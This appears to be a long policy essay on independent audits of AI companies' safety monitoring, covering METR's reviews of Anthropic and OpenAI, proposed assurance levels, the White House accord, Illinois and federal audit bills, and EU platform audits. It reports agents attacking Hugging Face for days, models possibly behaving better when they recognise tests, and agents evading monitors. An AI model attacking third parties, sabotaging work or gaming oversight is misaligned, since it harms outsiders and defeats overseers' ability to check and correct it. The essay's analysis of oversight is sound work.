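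That unusually candid footnote is direct evidence that dependence on access affects what a reviewer writes, even when the reviewer takes no fee. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. METR's worry is reasonable as long as companies can refuse access. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

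### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In most of METR's work with Anthropic, the company writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR reviews the argument. The practice began with a pilot, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared both the full and the redacted drafts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found some of the support for it weak. Anthropic had not examined in depth whether the model behaved better in tests because it recognised them, and its evidence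 about the limits of the model's abilities came mainly from a small staff survey. METR also recommended increasing monitoring coverage of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10% to nearly 100%.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and directed readers to the first review. If a reviewer published only its final review, a company could fix a weak argument before publication and nobody would learn that the reviewer had found it.

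In May, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer to the key question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

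Five employees first chose higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to discuss their replies. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That evidence is useful, but it only becomes available after a model is released, so it can't inform the decision to release it.

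In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a lighter review under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for which they had seen only the company's internal report.

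A deeper assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is based on what a model can do, while a monitor's trigger threshold is based on a score, but both raise the same problem for an auditor. A company that sets a threshold and also judges whether it has been reached can delay the consequences by interpreting the evidence in its own favor.

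Outsiders have little chance of settling that question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

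| METR's review | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, Anthropic on sabotage | Full report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026, Anthropic on automated research | Report, private supplement, answers to questions | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| August 2026, OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts, message records, nine researchers | Redact | OpenAI capped direct quotations and removed some details |
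| October 2026, Anthropic on misalignment | Internal report only | Redact or veto | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| November 2026, Anthropic on the pace of its research | Extensive private data | Redact | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

METR's terms have improved. In March it accepted a veto over the whole review and said it wanted to move to redaction only, and it described its November terms as a right to redact. But as METR's access deepened, Anthropic withheld more of what METR learned. This isn't surprising, since deeper access exposes more confidential material, but it means readers had to take the most on trust in the review for which METR had the deepest access.

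Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, had warned about this kind of trust a few weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature because the companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She also argued that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose grounds are hidden.

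Her objection is strong against an audit that tries to certify a model as safe, but weaker against an audit of a monitor. Seeded tests work even if scientists can't yet identify a model's hidden aims. However, they provide little evidence about forms of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to plant, so her objection still partly applies.

### The proposal for a profession

METR negotiates its terms case by case. Brundage and colleagues want to replace such arrangements with a profession that has common standards. Brundage is at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that former OpenAI staff founded AVERI to set standards for audits of AI models. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to look closely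 at how the proposal would police auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence a reader can place in the result. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires access to more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of the organisation.

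At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor would assume even less and examine the full range of the company's systems and decisions. At AAL-4, it could rule out any company deception serious enough to change the result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was technically or organisationally feasible yet and called for research and pilots to make them so.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that AAL-4 is still far off. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. An AAL-4 auditor would have to verify this without relying on OpenAI's word, probably by pulling the records directly from the company's systems. The employee-like access that Anthropic now offers seems closer to AAL-2, though that depends on which systems and staff the reviewers can reach.

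### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might find that a classifier misses less than 1% of planted requests for help with biological weapons. That finding would apply only to the version and trigger threshold tested, and only while traffic stayed roughly the same. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, any earlier finding of this kind would have lapsed.

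Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its low estimate of sabotage risk would also apply to later models. In its March review, METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If another developer did so with weaker safeguards, the model would have more opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic, and part of the argument for the low estimate would fail.

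The company usually learns before the auditor that an assumption has failed, and an auditor who isn't told can't withdraw the finding. The proposal therefore includes automated checks for changes in a system's settings and behaviour. Such a check might have caught the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms if it had covered them.

The same mechanisms are meant to address the complaint that audits are too slow. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, open a new review after a major release or incident, and leave fast-changing systems to automated monitoring. A lot of evidence supports the complaint. For example, METR began its review of the automated-research argument on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

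Tests go out of date, so faster reviews would solve only part of the problem. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without first building harder tasks. Krywko likewise reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Tests of monitors may go out of date more slowly than tests of ability, since a monitor should still catch a planted request for help building a bomb, but a more capable model could find new ways around the monitor.

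### Who would audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. For AI monitoring, such a body could plant its own harmful cases after an audit to check the auditor's stated miss rate.

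Finding staff for these reviews would be hard. The people who understand the leading systems best have often worked at the companies that build them, and many were paid partly in shares. Anthropic's rule against holding shares in the company under review doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest, because someone with shares in a rival could profit from a harsh verdict. The proposed disclosure rules and cooling-off periods would help, but the cooling-off periods would also keep qualified people out of a field that is short of them. Requiring a long wait before someone audits a former employer, and a shorter one before they audit other companies, might exclude fewer people.

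To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. Auditing organisations could also subcontract or form consortia, so that none of them needs experts in everything. This seems workable for audits of monitors. A statistician can check a sampling plan without knowing how to build a language model, and someone who has managed a fraud team can probably judge whether reviewers are handling a monitor's alarms properly. But fewer people can write convincing tests of whether an agent will evade its monitor.

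### Who would pay

METR avoids a conflict of interest over fees by not charging the companies it reviews, but few organisations could survive without those fees. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for independent assessment as unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field. Two proposals offer specific alternatives to having the audited company pay.

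Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, the leading AI companies would pay into a common fund, so an auditor's fee would no longer come directly from the company it audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. But if the companies also governed the fund, they would share an interest in choosing lenient auditors, so the plan depends on who controls the spending. Researchers have tested central funding with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

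The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, in response to companies doing their own evaluations or selecting the outside evaluators. A clearinghouse could end companies' control over who evaluates them if it also assigned the evaluators. It would hold a lot of power, since an evaluator that fell out with it could lose both its accreditation and its income, but that seems less dangerous than letting each company choose its own evaluator.

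### When the company can say no

METR's experience at OpenAI shows that changing who pays an auditor doesn't remove its dependence on access. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when problems emerge. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Under those rules, investigators who found that agents had attacked another company for days could also have asked why the monitoring had not stopped the agents.

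A company would still have to agree to the rules, so the proposal includes ways to discourage refusal. Governments could require audits from any AI company that sells to them, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence, and insurers could ask for an audit before covering a company's AI risks. These pressures might persuade a company that needs public contracts or affordable insurance, but one that can do without both could still refuse.

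## The American audit rules of 2026

In 2026, American politicians tried to make it harder for AI companies to avoid an outside audit. The Illinois legislature voted in May to require yearly audits from 2028. In June and July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal licensing of auditors, which Congress has not enacted. In September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for an external auditor. Under all of these arrangements, the company chooses and hires its own auditor.

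### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company needs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team checks that monitoring and detection are working and that staff fix any problems. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

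This is closer to an audit of monitoring than anything in the Illinois act, which mostly concerns a company's written safety plan. The board committee could also be useful, because directors can order managers to change a trigger threshold, which METR cannot do. Listed companies already have similar committees for their accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. But directors answer to shareholders, and a missed alarm mostly harms people outside the company. The published commitments don't entitle a regulator or the public to see the auditor's report.

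The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for finishing the first audit.

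The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will presumably check. An auditor hired early could object to a weak standard before the company adopts it, but only if the company shows the auditor a draft. The short deadline also favours reviewers the companies already know, since few organisations can do this work and nobody has time to train new ones.

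Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Schellman, an auditing firm that could gain from stricter rules, has also criticised the accord.

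The best argument for the accord is that it could put an external auditor to work in all six companies a year before Illinois requires any audit. A company could make its promise much more credible by publishing the auditor's name, contract terms and findings. Without at least the name and terms, outsiders can't tell a serious audit from a short consulting job.

### Illinois audits the company's own plan

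The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The detailed audit terms come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text. The Senate adopted two more amendments before it voted, so the enacted wording may differ in places. The summary of the final bill still includes yearly independent audits and rules on access and publication.

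The amendment applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a sufficiently large model. Each company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous. From 2028, the company must hire a third party every year to check whether it has met these requirements.

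The audit is mostly about compliance. Suppose the chatbot's harmful conversations were all about building weapons, and its operator had committed in its framework to using the higher threshold, at which the monitor misses 30 of 100. The auditor would check that the monitor ran at that threshold. The operator could pass even if the threshold was far too high, because the operator wrote the framework. If the company has broken the rules, the report must include recommendations, but these are about how to comply better.

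A compliance audit can still find serious failures. If Anthropic's framework had promised that its biological-weapons classifiers would run on all traffic, the eleven months in which they were off on contractor platforms would have been a clear breach. But a company can reduce its risk of failing by promising less. The requirement to publish its framework and justify any material change within 30 days limits this somewhat.

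The amendment has two main rules on independence. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the results. An auditor therefore can't own the company's shares or earn a bonus for a clean report. The company could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one after a single report. It could also keep the lenient auditor indefinitely, because the amendment doesn't require rotation.

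The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. A right to materials doesn't clearly include a right to question staff or use live systems, so an auditor might be unable to insist on seeded tests in live traffic.

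Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who are entitled only to that version. The company must describe and justify what it removed, but the audit provisions don't give the auditor a right to tell readers whether the removals matter. METR has had that right in its voluntary reviews, so the legal minimum is weaker than current practice on this point.

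Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits and that the state judges to be at least roughly as strict as its own rules. The White House accord presumably wouldn't qualify, since it requires nothing.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern who may act as an auditor. SB 813 deals with designated verification organisations, and designation can keep out unqualified auditors. AB 1405 deals with a register of AI auditors, where readers can look up an unfamiliar firm. Neither measure by itself prevents a company from choosing the most lenient eligible auditor.

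### Federal licences and seven-day deadlines

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, goes much further. It would create "independent verification organisations", private auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal AI standards centre that has tested Anthropic's classifiers by attacking them. Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have to retain a licensed auditor and be audited every six months.

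Applicants would have to disclose their funding, show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their methods. CAISI would have to revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or let its methods become obsolete. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether the company followed them, so an operator with a bad threshold could no longer pass just by documenting it.

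The draft also includes a legal version of the expiring findings that Brundage and colleagues propose. When an auditor determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this to CAISI. The company then has seven days to respond, and its response must include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the planned changes are enough. Within 21 days of the auditor's report, the company must tell the auditor what it has done.

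This procedure would suit AI monitoring well, because companies retrain classifiers and change thresholds between audits. But the first seven days begin only once the auditor reaches its conclusion. The draft's audit provisions give the auditor access on request but don't require the company to report changes unprompted, so an outdated finding could stand until the next audit.

Another seven-day deadline is harder to defend. If an auditor determines that a company's breach of the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has seven days to refer the matter to the federal attorney general and to any state attorneys general who have opted in. A week is a long time if the danger is imminent. OpenAI's agents needed only days to break into Hugging Face. The same draft requires companies to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk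 of death or serious injury.

The referral duty is also narrow, since it applies only when the danger comes from the company's failure to comply. An auditor that found an imminent danger at a compliant company would have to file the ordinary report with CAISI, but would have no duty to alert a prosecutor. A simpler rule would require the auditor to report any imminent danger within a day, even if the company had complied.

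CAISI could order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles a back-check, a second measurement that tests whether the first auditor reported truthfully. But the company would again hire the auditor, and the draft doesn't require it to choose a different one. A back-check by the firm that made the original finding would be nearly worthless, so the provision's value would depend on how CAISI used it.

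### Immunity for the auditor

The June draft would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had audited, except where an auditor's wilful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. Someone who had lost only money or property could not sue the auditor, even for deliberate wrongdoing. Victims who could sue would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. An auditor that had followed its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

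There is a reasonable case for giving auditors some protection from lawsuits. A small auditing organisation can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and may not find an insurer willing to cover one. Without protection, the few capable organisations might decline to do audits, leaving the companies with even fewer auditors to choose from. Fear of lawsuits could also lead auditors to write long reports with too many qualifications to be useful.

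The draft also protects negligent auditors, who would mainly risk losing their licence, and only if the regulator noticed the negligence. A cap on damages, perhaps a multiple of the audit fee, would make the risk insurable and still give the auditor something to lose. That seems better than near-total immunity, particularly when the auditor depends on the company it audits for its income.

Lawsuits can also expose an auditor's mistakes, and the draft provides few other ways to do so. It doesn't require anyone to publish the audit reports, and it exempts CAISI's copies from freedom-of-information requests. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, but independent researchers could not compare several of them and notice that one auditor never found anything wrong.

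The audit provisions would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would be due within a year, leaving time for only about five audits. The draft does not require auditor rotation, and a rule that replaced auditors after three years or more would not take effect before the provisions expired. An expiry date forces Congress to look at the results, but much of the evidence would come from confidential reports.

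### What the FRONTIER Act changes

The sponsors introduced a bill with a revised version of the audit system on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill as part of the broader framework of the June discussion draft. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no later action.

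The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into two groups. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, with the same rules on financial interests and pay. The auditor would not need a licence but would have a right of access to records, staff and systems as well as materials, which would make seeded tests more feasible.

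A "very large" developer is one that has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It would also have to retain a licensed auditor to assess it continuously and report at least every six months. The June draft would have applied this stricter review to any covered company with $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the new bill, some substantial companies would therefore be checked on whether they follow their own plans, without a licensed auditor judging whether those plans are any good.

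The bill would improve the terms of audits for the largest companies. The auditor would send its report to the company and to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. METR, by contrast, sends its drafts to the company first and has changed wording in response. The company could still dispute a finding under the bill, but the government would already have the auditor's original wording.

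The second improvement is to the rule for revoking an auditor's licence. Under the June draft, CAISI would have to revoke the licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An auditor that discovered a serious flaw in a model it had already approved would therefore put its own business at risk by reporting it. The FRONTIER Act lets the auditor keep its licence if it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the company didn't carry out. This makes honest reporting the safer choice, at least in the auditor's dealings with the regulator.

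An adverse finding could also lead to a suspension or a fine. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Breaking the transparency and reporting rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). For a company with over $5 billion in revenue, that fine would matter only if a violation lasted for months, so the power to suspend a model is the stronger threat.

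The licensed assessments might start late because their one-year deadline begins only when the Under Secretary licenses an auditor with the capacity to take on a client. That avoids requiring companies to hire auditors that don't exist, but a slow or unwilling official could postpone the whole system.

| | White House accord | Illinois amendment | June draft | FRONTIER Act, largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
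| Status | Voluntary, in force | Act passed, audits from 2028 | Discussion draft | In House committees as of September |
| Who picks the auditor | The company | The company | The company, among licensed auditors | The company, among licensed auditors |
| Who licenses it | Nobody | Nobody | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who pays | The company | The company, regardless of results | The company | The company |
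| What the auditor may see | No terms announced | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who gets the report | Board committee | The company, then officials and the public with redactions | CAISI and state attorneys general who opt in | The company and the Under Secretary together |
| Rotation rule | None announced | None | None | None in the licensing rules |
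| Limit on false alarms or misses | None announced | None | None | None in the assessment rules |

### Audits without error rates

The two federal texts use the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" instead of an error rate. A company reaches that level when its safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this test to a monitor, an auditor would have to estimate how much good the model will do, how likely a disaster is and how much the monitor reduces that likelihood. Two careful auditors could agree that a monitor misses 10% of weapons requests and still disagree about whether that is acceptable. The test also permits more misses when the model is more useful.

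A fixed legal limit wouldn't be much better, because the right balance depends on how severe and how rare the harm is. A low cap on false alarms would have penalized Anthropic for blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, though this was a defensible short-term precaution. A cap on misses alone could lead companies to block far too much.

The regulator could instead require every audit report to include the miss rate, the false-positive rate, the number of seeded tests used to calculate them and the share of traffic the monitor covers. It could do this before anyone agrees on the ideal threshold. Both federal texts direct the regulator to set minimum requirements for assessments, so it could add this rule without another act of Congress.

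The definition of catastrophe also leaves out many alarms. Illinois and the federal texts use nearly the same one: a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's rule for calling the police would fall outside that definition, so an auditor could have certified full compliance after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, without reading the rule.

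Lawmakers may have good reasons to start with the largest disasters, and an audit that covered everything might be too shallow. But the same software and review teams may handle flags about both weapons and individual violence. If reviewers are closing the violence flags without reading them, an auditor would want to know whether they do the same with the weapons flags.

The incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. The June draft counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. Anthropic's contractor gap would fit that description, though it apparently did little harm. The FRONTIER Act replaces this with a narrower list of incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a mistaken setting switched off the monitor and nobody got hurt, the outage would probably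 not count under the July bill or the Illinois amendment.

That change may have spared the regulator many trivial reports, since every false negative is arguably a failure of mitigation, but it also removed a useful source of evidence. A better rule might cover any outage that affects more than a set share of traffic or lasts more than a set number of days.

### Models below the line

All of these duties depend on a coverage threshold. Illinois and the June draft define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold. The total includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

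On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high.

Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer, because a company needs to have trained only one model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above it. But the required framework applies only to models above the threshold. An auditor could therefore check Anthropic's compliance in full without examining the monitors on most of the Claude models released in 2026. A company that kept every model below the threshold would not need an audit, whatever its revenue.

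If public estimates are regularly wrong, as Kaplan's remark suggests, regulators can't tell from public information which companies and models the law covers. They have to rely on each company's own count or inspect its training records. The first audit of any company near the threshold should probably be an audit of that count.

Better training methods will make the problem worse. Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026, enough to reach the threshold, would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027. In 2028, when Illinois's audits begin, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, or a ninth of the threshold.

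The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and take improvements in efficiency into account. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, and more efficient training is a reason to lower the computing threshold. In Illinois and under the June draft, officials could recommend a change, but the legislature would have to make it.

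A company can calculate in advance whether it will cross a computing threshold, and such a threshold spares universities and small firms from expensive audits. Measuring models' abilities directly would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but it would lead to disputes. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, and a company facing a costly audit would have more reason to dispute the result.

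An easier solution would be to use the spending figures in the FRONTIER Act. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI development is not a small firm in need of protection, so the law could cover all of its general-purpose models, regardless of how much computation each one used. This would bring most of Anthropic's 2026 models back within the audit, though it would still miss a small company with an unusually efficient and dangerous model.

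### Support and opposition

OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits on 15 September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports parts of the bill and had never endorsed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, also welcomed the bill. Fathom takes no donations from companies, so it lacks the financial interest an auditing firm would have.

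The main argument for private auditors with public licences is flexibility. A statute that specified how to test a classifier would be out of date within months, whereas an auditor can change its methods and remain accountable to the regulator for them. The auditor also risks losing a valuable licence. Without licensing, a company could hire almost any firm with a plausible claim to expertise.

Trump's view that companies should police themselves is the plainest argument against compulsory audits. Companies know their own systems best, and every outsider with access could leak secrets. The bills allow security rules and confidentiality agreements to limit the risk of leaks. Companies' knowledge of their systems is a weak argument against audits, because it doesn't remove an operator's incentive to set its thresholds too high.

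Many opponents of state regulation accept some federal rules but object to having fifty different sets. The June draft states that AI development needs uniform federal oversight to protect the economy and international competition. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this ban would last three years. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would similarly block new state requirements on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting.

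One audit under one set of rules would be cheaper than several. But if the federal override of state rules took effect before federal audits began, it could leave a gap. A federal law passed in late 2027 might cancel Illinois's first audits, due from January 2028, and not require its own until nearly a year later. Congress could avoid this by letting state audits continue until a federal auditor had reported on the same company.

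A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft does too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Some of the draft's weaknesses come from the market it would create. If eight companies had to hire licensed auditors and only four auditors had licences, each auditor would have two clients on average. Although legally independent of the AI industry, an auditor could lose half its income by offending one client.

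The licence requirement could even make this worse for a while, since it limits the number of competitors and gives the remaining auditors a regular income to protect. Disclosing funding wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone would already know who paid. A regulator that assigned auditors to companies, or at least had to approve their dismissal, would address it more directly.

Requiring companies to change auditors periodically would help keep auditors from becoming too familiar with their clients, and European rules for large online platforms already limit how long an auditor may serve. The federal regulator could probably add a similar limit through its conflict-of-interest regulations. But with only four auditors, a company would soon run out of new ones, and each auditor would know that a departing client might need to hire it again a few years later.

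## European audits of online platforms' monitoring

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, has required the largest services to undergo a yearly outside audit since 2023. This applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Many of these companies use software to find and remove illegal or forbidden posts, much as AI companies use classifiers, and the audits cover what the platforms and search engines report about that software. The three yearly rounds of audit reports released so far are a record of what happens when operators pick and pay their own auditors.

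### What the auditor may and must do

Article 37 of the act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars an auditor from serving the same company for more than ten consecutive years, accepting a fee that depends on the result, or selling the company related services in the year before or after the audit. The first audited period began in 2023, so the ten-year limit won't force any auditor out until about 2033. The ban on related services doesn't cover ordinary financial audits, so a firm can still have a second contract with the same client that it doesn't want to lose.

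The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets out how the audits are carried out. The auditor has a right to access data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. For each duty in the act, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: "positive" if the company complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but could improve, and "negative" if it did not. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

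The auditor must also set and publish a materiality threshold, the size of error beyond which its conclusions would reasonably change. The outcome can depend on which figure the auditor applies the threshold to. Suppose a platform reports that 1% of its automatic removals are mistakes, and the true figure is 2%. An auditor that tolerates a 5% deviation would reject the reported error rate because it is half the true rate. If the platform had instead reported 99% accuracy, the auditor would accept the figure because the true accuracy is 98%.

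Samples must be representative, and the platform may not interfere in choosing them. Such a sample is good for estimating how many removals were mistaken but, as in the chatbot example, will contain very few misses. The regulation lets auditors divide the data into relevant groups, so they could probably sample just below a trigger threshold, but it doesn't require them to.

The auditor must test the company's internal controls, but has to test the algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. The regulation's preamble suggests reproducing the company's accuracy figures and trying to defeat its systems, but this is guidance, and an auditor with no doubts can skip both.

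The most serious weakness is that the auditor bases its criteria on the company's own benchmarks. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Facebook set its own threshold for this of at least seven violations in a year, which triggered a 24-hour block. According to the preamble, an auditor who finds that the company met a benchmark but thinks the benchmark is too lax should answer "positive with comments". Holznagel objects that Article 37 requires auditors to judge compliance with the act itself, regardless of how the company interprets it.

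### Who did the audits and what they found

Three accounting firms did 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. Ernst & Young did ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

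KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |
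| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The overall audit opinion is almost useless for comparing companies because failing a single duty makes it negative. A platform with 80 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, and some got worse in the second round of audits. For example, the share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it.

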